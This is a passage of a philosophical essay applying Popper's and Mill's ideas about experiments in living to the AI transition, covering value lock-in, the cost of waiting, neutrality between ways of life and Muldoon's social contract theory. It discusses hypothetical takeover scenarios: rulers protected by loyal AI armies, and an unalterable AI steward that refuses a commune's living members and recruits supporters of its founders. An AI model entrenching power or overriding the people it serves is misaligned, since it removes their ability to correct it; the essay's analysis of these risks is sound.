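It can be hard to tell which reforms are small enough. When Popper wrote his main political books, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) argues that the distinction is hard to maintain for a deeper reason. Popper modeled reform on engineering, where people agree on what a machine is for, but citizens often disagree about ends, and his theory gives them no rational way to choose between them. Popper's partial answer was that people agree more easily about misery than about happiness. This works well for a famine, but less well for a community whose members are poor, devout and content.

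Many decisions about AI suit Popper's method. A city can try AI tutors in ten schools and drop them if the children learn less. Other decisions do not suit it. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot get the copies back. One country cannot try out superintelligence while the rest of the world waits for the results, because the effects would not stop at its border. And a society that created a million conscious AI systems could not reverse the decision without killing them.

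MacAskill's most dramatic example, in an essay for Forethought, is the race for unclaimed resources in the solar system. Whoever captured them might gain a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth. A country with a brief lead in technology could then permanently outgrow all its rivals without fighting them.

Most choices fall between the school and the solar system in how easily they can be undone. The OECD points out that people who clear an ancient forest can sometimes grow another that looks much like it, though its ecology will be different. A generation raised by AI companions could likewise decide to bring up its own children without them, but it would have to relearn how.

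### What could make a choice permanent

Most regimes that hoped to last forever fell quickly, and *AGI and Lock-in* describes some causes of their fall that AGI could remove. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier, but under a world government there would be no other countries to compare with. Many other regimes fell when their own soldiers turned against them or stood aside, but a ruler whose army consisted of loyal AI systems would not face that danger.

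New inventions have also upset old values, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once people, or their machines, had invented nearly everything worth inventing. The evidence that death drives changes in values is weaker than one might expect. Caplan thinks succession was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that without aging the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

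An institution that wanted to keep its values fixed might also have to restrict thought. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that it could prevent its AI systems from reasoning in ways that might change their values, even if this halted progress in philosophy. It would have the same motive to forbid experiments in living, since these also change what people value.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, written for Forethought, MacAskill describes ways values could become permanent without a world ruler. Two countries could program their armies and police to enforce a treaty that neither could later break. If settlers can easily defend star systems, the first division of space might last indefinitely. People may also learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could then choose to be certain of his faith forever, whatever the evidence, and communities might press their members to do this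 to prove their loyalty.

MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. So even he thinks most of that variance will probably remain after this century.

Others are less sure that lock-in can happen. Finnveden and his co-authors themselves treat the AI systems' lasting loyalty as the least certain step in their argument. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". On Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that the only story that comes close to explaining a permanent takeover is one in which a single AI system very rapidly outgrows everyone else, and he finds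 that story unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years, though that would be too late to help anyone who wanted to try a different way of living before then.

These doubts reduce the value of waiting without removing it. Suppose there is only a one in five chance that plan A would be permanent, and that otherwise the society could switch to B as soon as A went badly. If we ignore the harm A does before the switch, adopting A now is worth 72 on average. Waiting for a perfect trial is still worth 75, so the gain from waiting falls from 15 to 3. A skeptic like Hanson can therefore accept the reasoning about option value and still think society should wait only when it would lose little by waiting.

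### Experiments that bind later generations

An experiment in living can close options too. Imagine a religious commune whose founders train an AI steward to manage its land, money and school according to their beliefs, and design it so that nobody can alter it. Fifty years later the founders are dead, and most of their grandchildren want to let girls study engineering, but the steward refuses. The grandchildren may leave, but they can't change the community they grew up in, and the steward will use the commune's money to recruit new members who agree with the founders.

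People have tried to bind later generations with wills. When the Philadelphia banker Stephen Girard died in 1831, he left most of his fortune to found a boarding school for poor white orphan boys. The school admitted its first black students only in 1968, after years of lawsuits. Girard's trustees could have changed their minds, and the courts could overrule them. An AI steward might follow its founder's instructions more strictly than any human trustee, and a state that depended on similar systems might be less able to overrule it.

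English judges began to limit such control in the seventeenth century. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, owners can tie up their property for no longer than the life of someone already alive plus 21 years. The rule largely exempts charities, which is why Girard's conditions could last so long. Lawmakers could set a similar limit for AI stewards, after which the living members would decide whether to keep the founders' instructions.

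Mill gives a reason for such a limit in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. He argues that the law should not enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery, because "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom". His argument covers only people who bind themselves, but founders have even less claim to bind their grandchildren. An unchangeable steward also spoils the experiment, because outsiders can no longer tell which rules the members would have kept.

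### The lock-in paradox

Somebody has to stop one community or country from ending everyone else's experiments. MacAskill thinks leaving societies alone would not be enough. In passages that Hanson quotes, he argues that if the ideologies with the greatest military power tried to eliminate their rivals, they would eventually suppress all the others. He therefore wants lasting protection for free speech, and even suggests international norms against any country becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one firm from taking over a market. Such protections must themselves be locked in, which leads to the lock-in paradox.

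Finnveden and his co-authors describe an institution that could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For example, it could permanently ban weapons that might destroy civilization while leaving people free to decide how to live. But the methods that would keep such an institution faithful to democracy are largely the same as those that would keep one faithful to a dictator.

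This is why Hanson distrusts a central authority that restrains competition. Values could also stop changing without one, if competition among many groups slowly favored those that spread best, but he guesses that they would converge much faster with one. Popper had a similar worry and, according to Cornelissen, regarded "the control of the controller" as the most fundamental problem of politics.

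One reply is to make the authority temporary. In another essay for Forethought, MacAskill recommends making any new arrangements for governing the world explicitly temporary. This helps only if somebody can enforce the time limit. The Roman Republic traditionally appointed dictators for no more than six months, but Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BCE and for life in 44 BCE. MacAskill fears a similar pattern, in which a ruler uses each period in power to secure a longer one. A group of senators murdered Caesar soon afterwards, but people might be unable to remove a ruler protected by loyal AI systems.

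MacAskill also wants to divide the power. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), which summarizes and excerpts a podcast interview, he says that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views and few reasons to reconsider them. He would prefer several democracies to build superintelligence together, because they are unlikely all to become authoritarian. If five countries each had an independent one in five chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so would be about one in 3,000. Each country would also want the shared AI system to refuse to help any leader stage a coup.

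But the five chances would not be independent if the same technology tempted every government or the same flaw affected the AI system they shared. The interviewer also pointed out that such a project would have to eliminate its competitors to stay in the lead, which had struck some readers as a perfect preparation for a power grab. MacAskill conceded that there is "a huge tension" but defended the project mainly as safer than one run by the United States alone.

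His most attractive reply compares the task to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, which the summary describes as locking in a process of deliberation that allows experiments, rather than a particular outcome. The comparison is good partly because it also shows what can go wrong. The delegates wrote a procedure for amending the Constitution, but they barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. They also required three-quarters of the states to approve each amendment, which gave the slave states a veto. The country abolished slavery only in 1865, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. So a locked-in process can protect some outcomes for a long time, especially when the people harmed by those outcomes had no part in designing the process.

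The delegates had also escaped from an earlier lock-in. The Articles of Confederation, which then governed the states, declared their union perpetual and required every state legislature to agree to any change. The convention ignored this requirement and let the new Constitution take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. An AI system that enforced the Articles would have stopped the delegates. Under a constitution for the AI transition, people might no longer be able to break the rules when necessary, so it would need a lawful way to replace even its most basic ones.

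Acting early also has risks. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that nobody knows what the world will be like after AGI, so a space treaty signed now might hinder a better one that superintelligent AI could help write. This is a strong reason to give early treaties an end date, but a weaker reason to go without them, since countries could start claiming resources before anyone writes the better treaty.

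Hanson and MacAskill disagree largely about what would happen if nobody built a central authority. Hanson thinks many competing powers would probably survive, in which case the authority would create most of the danger it was supposed to prevent. MacAskill expects even a small lead in AI to grow into a decisive advantage. If he is right, somebody will have overwhelming power anyway, and several governments that can block one another are safer than one that nobody can block. But this argument supports a much weaker authority than a long reflection lasting many centuries would seem to need. Institutions that prevent empire, which Schliesser accuses MacAskill of neglecting, would leave less for any central authority to do.

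### Who bears the cost of waiting

About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, a 25-year delay would lead to about 150 million preventable deaths, and no later generation could bring those people back. People who count every future generation equally can easily treat such a delay as negligible. If civilization lasts a million years, they can reason, 25 years is only 0.0025 percent of that time, and even a small improvement in the final choice would outweigh the wait.

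The OECD makes a similar point about climate change. Governments that postpone action until the science improves may avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet keeps warming while they wait. Both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects, so the value of keeping options open is a reason to act as well as a reason to wait.

Schliesser complains that present people's needs count for very little in MacAskill's overall position. Popper would have objected too, because he held that we may not treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the lasting happiness of later ones. His rule counts against a long delay if AI could relieve a great deal of suffering soon. But it also counts against rushing, because people alive today would be among the first victims if a dictator or a misaligned AI system took over.

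People who recommend waiting have often not had to wait themselves. Condorcet's plan for gradual emancipation, for example, would have made the slaves wait. In 1963 Martin Luther King Jr. wrote from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, that for black Americans "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". Rich and healthy people can likewise bear a slow AI transition much more easily than the roughly 800 million people who live in extreme poverty.

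Some delays would do very little harm to living people. Nobody alive today needs humans to settle another star system, and hardly anyone would suffer if parents had to wait 50 years before they could design their children's values. Governments could also let AI help to develop malaria vaccines without letting it enforce a permanent constitution. Slowing AI research as a whole is much harder to justify to the people it would harm, because the same models that could strengthen a dictator might also design new drugs. If research were delayed by 25 years, a patient who expects to live three years could die for lack of such a drug, and the people who benefited from the delay could never compensate her.

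## Whether the argument is neutral between ways of life

A strict Calvinist might object that the things an open future seems to require, including rival communities, public records and a way out for every member, amount to a liberal society under another name. Schliesser makes a similar complaint about MacAskill's "morally exploratory" values, and adds that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without authorization from living or future people. If the Calvinist is right, people who reject liberalism have no more reason to keep futures open than to adopt any other creed they don't believe.

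Philosophers have accused earlier liberals of the same thing. Charles Larmore argued that Mill wanted laws that were neutral between views of the good life but defended them by appealing to individuality, which many people do not value. Larmore thought liberals needed "a neutral justification of neutrality". Thomas Nagel made a similar charge against John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society or their own conception of the good. Nagel replied that, by setting up the choice this way, Rawls had already assumed an individualist ideal, in which the best anyone can wish for is to pursue his own path unimpeded.

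### The epistemic reply

Gerald Gaus defends Mill in *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*. He points out that Mill gave many arguments for liberty, so that readers who rejected one could accept another. A law can be neutral between two citizens even if each supports it for a reason the other rejects. Mill's praise of individuality is therefore compatible with neutrality, provided that people who don't value individuality have some other reason to support liberty.

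The argument from learning gives anyone who thinks some ways of life are better than others a reason to allow experiments in living, because experiments can help show which ways are better. Gaus adds that people want their beliefs about how to live to be justified, and Mill held that a belief is justified only if others are free to contest it. Allowing debate about ways of life but forbidding people to live differently would be like letting physicists argue but not run experiments.

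According to Gaus, this reply applies to everyone who thinks that some ways of life are better than others, that we have an interest in finding out which, and that we can have justified beliefs about them. It does not apply to a relativist, who thinks no way of life is better than another, or to someone who would rather not know. Still, many more people accept these premises than share Mill's ideal of individuality.

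### Neutral reasons and unequal effects

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what neutrality means. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes several versions. A state violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy includes a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good. It violates neutrality of effect when its policy makes some conceptions more successful than others and the state does nothing to compensate.

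The epistemic defense does well by the standard of neutral justification. A government that keeps options open because nobody yet knows which lives are best has not judged in favor of any of them. But a policy can easily meet this standard and still favor one way of life. Patten imagines legislators who don't know whether a religion is true but make it official to strengthen the state's authority. Their reason is neutral, yet they have favored one church. Similarly, a government could teach every child to be open-minded purely because open-minded people learn more from experiments in living. Closed-minded communities would lose members even though the government's reason was neutral.

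The epistemic defense is not neutral in its effects. An open society suits communities that recruit adults and publish their results, and it disadvantages those that depend on isolation. But Patten observes that almost no policy is neutral in this sense. Freedom of speech and religion make dull or unpopular ways of life harder to sustain than they would be if their members could not leave. Lock-in would have far more unequal effects, since it could end every way of life but one. So unequal effects are a weak objection to keeping options open, although defenders should not promise that every community will flourish.

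Patten prefers a third standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to help or hinder rival conceptions of the good equally. A town that lets any group book its field for any team sport treats softball and cricket players alike, even if there are too few cricketers for a game. A society could meet this standard by offering every community the same legal protection and access to land.

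Subsidizing unusual communities would make trials more varied, but it is harder to reconcile with equal treatment. Patten thinks it unfair to tax people who have no interest in lacrosse to build an expensive lacrosse facility, and a family content with suburban life might object to subsidizing a commune on the same grounds. The subsidy can be defended to people who might someday change how they live, because they are paying for knowledge they might use, much as they pay for medical research. But a devout Hutterite would be paying for results he had resolved to ignore. The subsidy would therefore not be neutral, though it might still be right, since Patten treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can outweigh.

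### Muldoon's alternative to public reason

Rawls's later answer to disagreement was public reason. Fumagalli (2019) explains in *Perspectives That Matter* that public reason requires moral and political rules to be acceptable or justifiable to everyone they would be imposed on. In Rawls's version, citizens should defend basic laws with political values they share. For example, a Catholic who wants to change the law on marriage should appeal to a value like equal citizenship and not only to Church teaching.

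In *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, Muldoon (2015) starts from Mill's worry about pressure to conform and argues that a political culture is justified by people's ability to reject consensus views and try alternatives. Suppose a town requires everyone to stay in school until 18. On Rawls's approach, its council looks for reasons that all residents could accept. On Muldoon's, the council must also let dissenters try something else, such as apprenticeships at 15, and be willing to change the rule if their children do well.

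In the passages Schliesser quotes, Muldoon says that experiments in living produce reasons nobody had before, so justification is never finished and becomes part of "a permanent competition of perspectives". Muldoon also reads Mill as holding that a society is more secure when fewer people share the same conception of the good, which reverses the usual assumption that agreement makes institutions legitimate.

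Muldoon developed the theory in a 2016 book. In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, a symposium named after the book, Scott describes how groups would bargain over rights and public goods under the theory. For example, people who hold traditional Lakota beliefs may care more about having Devils Tower in Wyoming to themselves during a ritual than about the right to preach in public. They could give up something else in return for climbers agreeing to stay away at those times. Each side has to be better off by its own standards, but the sides need not agree about why, and later generations can renegotiate.

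This theory has the advantage over public reason that it requires less agreement and is meant to be revised. Muldoon notes that past social contract theorists presented their theories as complete accounts of justice, although the problems of their own time shaped each one. A theory of justice that philosophers finished just before the AI transition would probably have the same defect. Muldoon's view also gives a reason to object to lock-in even when the locked-in values are good, because even an excellent constitution would lose its justification once nobody could reject it.

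Gaus objects, as he did to applying Hong and Page's theorem to societies, that people with different values disagree about what counts as a discovery. Muldoon replies that an experiment yields many separate findings, which people can weigh differently. Suppose a commune reports that its members live longer, pray less and see more of their children. A hedonist and a Calvinist can both use that report, even if they draw opposite conclusions. This is a good reply when someone can record what each side cares about, but nobody can record whether the members were saved, which matters to the Calvinist.

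Muldoon also thinks people should be more confident in a moral principle when more independent perspectives support it. Gaus objects that a Christian who accepts the verse in John's gospel that no one comes to the Father except through Jesus has no reason to be impressed when many other perspectives support the same principle. Muldoon calls this "a bullet I have to bite" but considers it a small one, because the only arrangement this Christian would find fully justified is a theocracy that everyone else would reject. He admits that his theory will appeal less to conservatives and suggests finding ways for them to preserve more stability locally.

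The theory also relies on more shared morality than Muldoon intends. In a review of Muldoon's *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, Frazer (2017) objects that Mill's experimenters risk mainly their own welfare, while political experiments endanger many people who never consented. When an experiment with basic rights fails, society may correct it too late to compensate the victims, and sometimes no victims survive. Frazer adds that people who could get their way by force will bargain only if they already accept some duty of reciprocity, which is close to what Rawls asked of them.

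Muldoon answers worries about power by arguing that people depend on one another in so many ways that everyone needs to be included in the bargain. In the symposium, Cynthia Stark recalls an example in which a trumpeter and a pianist divide up their evenings. The trumpeter gets 26 and the pianist 17, only because the pianist minds the noise more. Muldoon replies that a trumpeter who exploits this will later need something from the pianist or from others. That is usually true today, but a group whose AI systems grew its food, staffed its hospitals and guarded its borders might need nothing from anyone else. Mutual dependence could therefore fail just when lock-in became possible. During the AI transition, people's ability to reject the consensus would need protection that does not depend on their bargaining power.

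### A believer who already has the answer

Mill considered the objection that Christian morality is the whole truth, so any other view must be wrong. In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty*, he replied that the New Testament was never meant as a complete moral code. He argued that it corrects an older morality on particular points, and that modern ideas of duty to the public come from Greek and Roman sources. This reply depends on a disputed view of Christianity, whereas a neutral reply has to work even if Christian morality is the whole truth.

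A believer who denies premise 1 for herself may still accept it for others. She thinks most of humanity has the wrong values, and people can adopt hers only if they are free to change. This gives her a reason to oppose locking in today's mixture of opinions, but not to oppose locking in her own faith.

Mill's better argument against a believer who wants to impose her faith permanently is that others could use the same principle against her. He noted that Protestants who wanted to suppress Catholic practices would have to accept a rule that let Catholics suppress married clergy, and he dismissed the "logic of persecutors", who think they may persecute because they are right. The believer could answer that being right does make a difference. But she also has a practical reason for restraint, since another faith might win. Suppose she values a future permanently under her own faith at 100 and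 one permanently under a rival's at 0. If her side has a 10 percent chance of winning a struggle for control, she should prefer an open future as long as she values it at more than 10.

Suppose a believer's side already controls the most powerful AI systems and has a 90 percent chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 to her and defeat 0, an open future has to be worth more than 90 for her to prefer it. Her practical reason to keep the future open therefore weakens as her side approaches victory, which is when others most need her restraint. By then, defenders of an open future have to appeal to something she may not accept, such as fairness to people who disagree. The epistemic defense gives her grounds for a truce, but it is not neutral toward her, because it treats a question she considers settled as still open.

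### Goods that a whole society has to share

Frazer notes that some people value living among others like themselves, and would give up a good deal of wealth for it. Their preference may be mere prejudice, but some goods, such as a shared language, depend on nearly everyone taking part. In 1977, Quebec passed a law that sends most children to French-language schools, out of concern that French would gradually give way to English. If every family had chosen separately, each might have picked English for good reasons, and French might have declined even if most of them wanted it to survive.

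Gaus concludes from Mill's view of justified belief that if a way of life cannot exist where people are free to live otherwise, its adherents cannot be justified in thinking it good. That seems too strong for cases like Quebec's. When a shared practice collapses because nobody can sustain it alone, outsiders learn that it needs cooperation, but they don't learn whether it is worth having.

The argument from learning can accommodate such a practice by allowing variety between societies instead of within each one. If one country closes its shops every Sunday and another never does, people can compare them without either country having to be diverse in this respect. Dissenters in each would be burdened, so they need a real chance to leave, though leaving is difficult. The argument cannot accommodate a faith or ideology that needs the entire world in this way, because once the whole world had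 adopted it, there would be nothing to compare it with and nowhere for dissenters to go. The argument therefore rules out the only conditions under which its adherents think it could succeed, and they can fairly call that partisan.

### Commitments that lose their point if they stay open

A monk who regards his vows as a 25-year trial is arguably not living a monastic life. Much of what people value in marriage, religious faith and loyalty to a nation comes from not constantly asking whether something else would be better. If experiments in living required everyone to treat their own way of life as an experiment, they would destroy many of the ways of life that people most want to understand.

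They do not require that, however. The monk can consider his vows permanent while the law lets him leave and outsiders record how monks fare. Owen's villagers and Mill himself were part of experiments without thinking of their daily lives as tests. Societies can also let people choose how tightly to bind themselves. In 1997 Louisiana began offering "covenant marriage", which is harder to end than an ordinary one. Few couples have chosen it, but those who do can make a more demanding promise without preventing the state from changing the law later.

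This solution fails for people whose ideal includes a guarantee that later generations will keep it. Founders who believe they have made an eternal covenant with God want to know not only that members are wholehearted, but also that their great-grandchildren will be unable to abandon the covenant. An open future cannot give them this assurance, so they lose something that matters to them. But giving it to them would bind people who never made the promise, and that is a reason to refuse regardless of what anyone might learn.

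### Slavery and the options worth protecting

A permanent ban on slavery gives up no option value, because nobody needs another trial of it. People have practiced slavery for thousands of years, the enslaved have made plain what they thought of it, and emancipation tested many of the slaveholders' predictions.

The case against slavery should not rest only on its being uninformative, though. Somebody could invent a new form of bondage, perhaps one enforced by AI overseers, from which researchers would learn something. The epistemic defense alone would then count in favor of trying it. Mill's condition that experiments stop "short of injury to others" rules it out, but that condition is a moral judgment about how to treat people, not a finding about the best way to live. Patten reaches a similar limit from the value of giving everyone a fair opportunity to pursue their own conception of the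 good. A slaveholder who demands neutral treatment contradicts himself, because he claims an opportunity that he denies to his slaves.

The argument therefore gives most protection to ways of life that could still teach people something and are not known to be wrong:

| Way of life | Could people still learn much from it? | Known to be wrong? | Does the argument protect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of household that adults join freely | Yes | No | Strongly |
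| The fiftieth near copy of an existing commune | Very little | No | Hardly at all |
| A dying tradition that scholars have recorded well | Some, especially if conditions change | No | Weakly |
| Slavery as practiced in the past | Almost nothing | Yes | No |
| A new form of forced service | Possibly | Yes | No |

The third row will trouble many people. Members of a dying tradition do not value it as a source of data, and an argument that favors a strange, untried way of life over their ancestral one leaves out most of what they care about. They would have to defend their tradition on other grounds, such as Mill's point that different lives suit different people.

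"Known to be wrong" also needs a strict reading, because confident majorities have often been mistaken. Parliament kept sex between men a crime in England until 1967, and many supporters of the law would have said that such sex was known to be wrong. Unlike opponents of slavery, they could not point to unwilling victims whose testimony supported them. A practice should count as known to be wrong when it seriously injures people who have not agreed to it, not merely because most people find it repugnant. Even then, people may disagree about who can be injured. A ban on owning human beings does not settle whether owning a conscious AI system would be wrong, so a permanent ban should leave that question open.

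### Whether the case for diversity expires

Mill wrote that diversity would be a good "until mankind are much more capable" of seeing all sides of the truth. In the chapter on discussion he placed this stage at "an incalculable distance", but AI could bring it closer. If people and AI systems eventually found the best ways of life, nobody would need further trials, and the epistemic defense would give no reason against making the results permanent.

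Mill argued that diversity of opinion matters even when the accepted doctrine is the whole truth, because people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice and gradually lose sight of its meaning. He thought the same of practices, which tend to become mechanical unless original people keep reviving the reasons for them. This is a weaker case for experiments in living than the original one. Once everyone knew that a way of life was bad, nobody would have a duty to live that way to instruct others. Some people might volunteer, but others could learn much of the same from history and argument.

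Changing circumstances provide a stronger reason. The best way to live on Earth may not be the best way to live on Mars, and the best life for people who expect to live 80 years may be a poor one for people who expect to live 800. This reason would also weaken if change eventually stopped because nothing important was left to invent, but a society that had bound itself to one way of life before then would have done so too soon.

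People could also be wrong that they have found the best ways of life. If every community consulted the same AI adviser, they might all agree on a mistake, and in a population designed never to feel dissent, agreement would not be evidence of being right. Suppose people are 95 percent sure that they are right, and that if they are wrong, further experiments would soon find a way of life that made the rest of the future 20 percent better. Experimenting would then raise the expected value of the future by 1 percent, so it would be worth devoting up to about 1 percent of society's resources to it. If people were 99.9 percent sure, the figure would be only 0.02 percent. The case for experiments would weaken as knowledge grew, but merely leaving them legal might take even less than 0.02 percent of society's resources.

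People would still differ even if everyone knew everything about how to live. The search might end with a long list of good lives and advice about whom each one suits, and society would still need the variety that Mill compared to a warehouse full of coats. But this reason for variety lasts only as long as people differ. A government that could design its citizens could give them all the same tastes, and one way of life would then fit everybody. Someone relying on the epistemic defense could object that the government might have chosen the wrong life. If it had chosen the right one, anyone who still thought something had been lost would have to say that variety among people is good in itself, and the Calvinist could reasonably ask why he should believe that.
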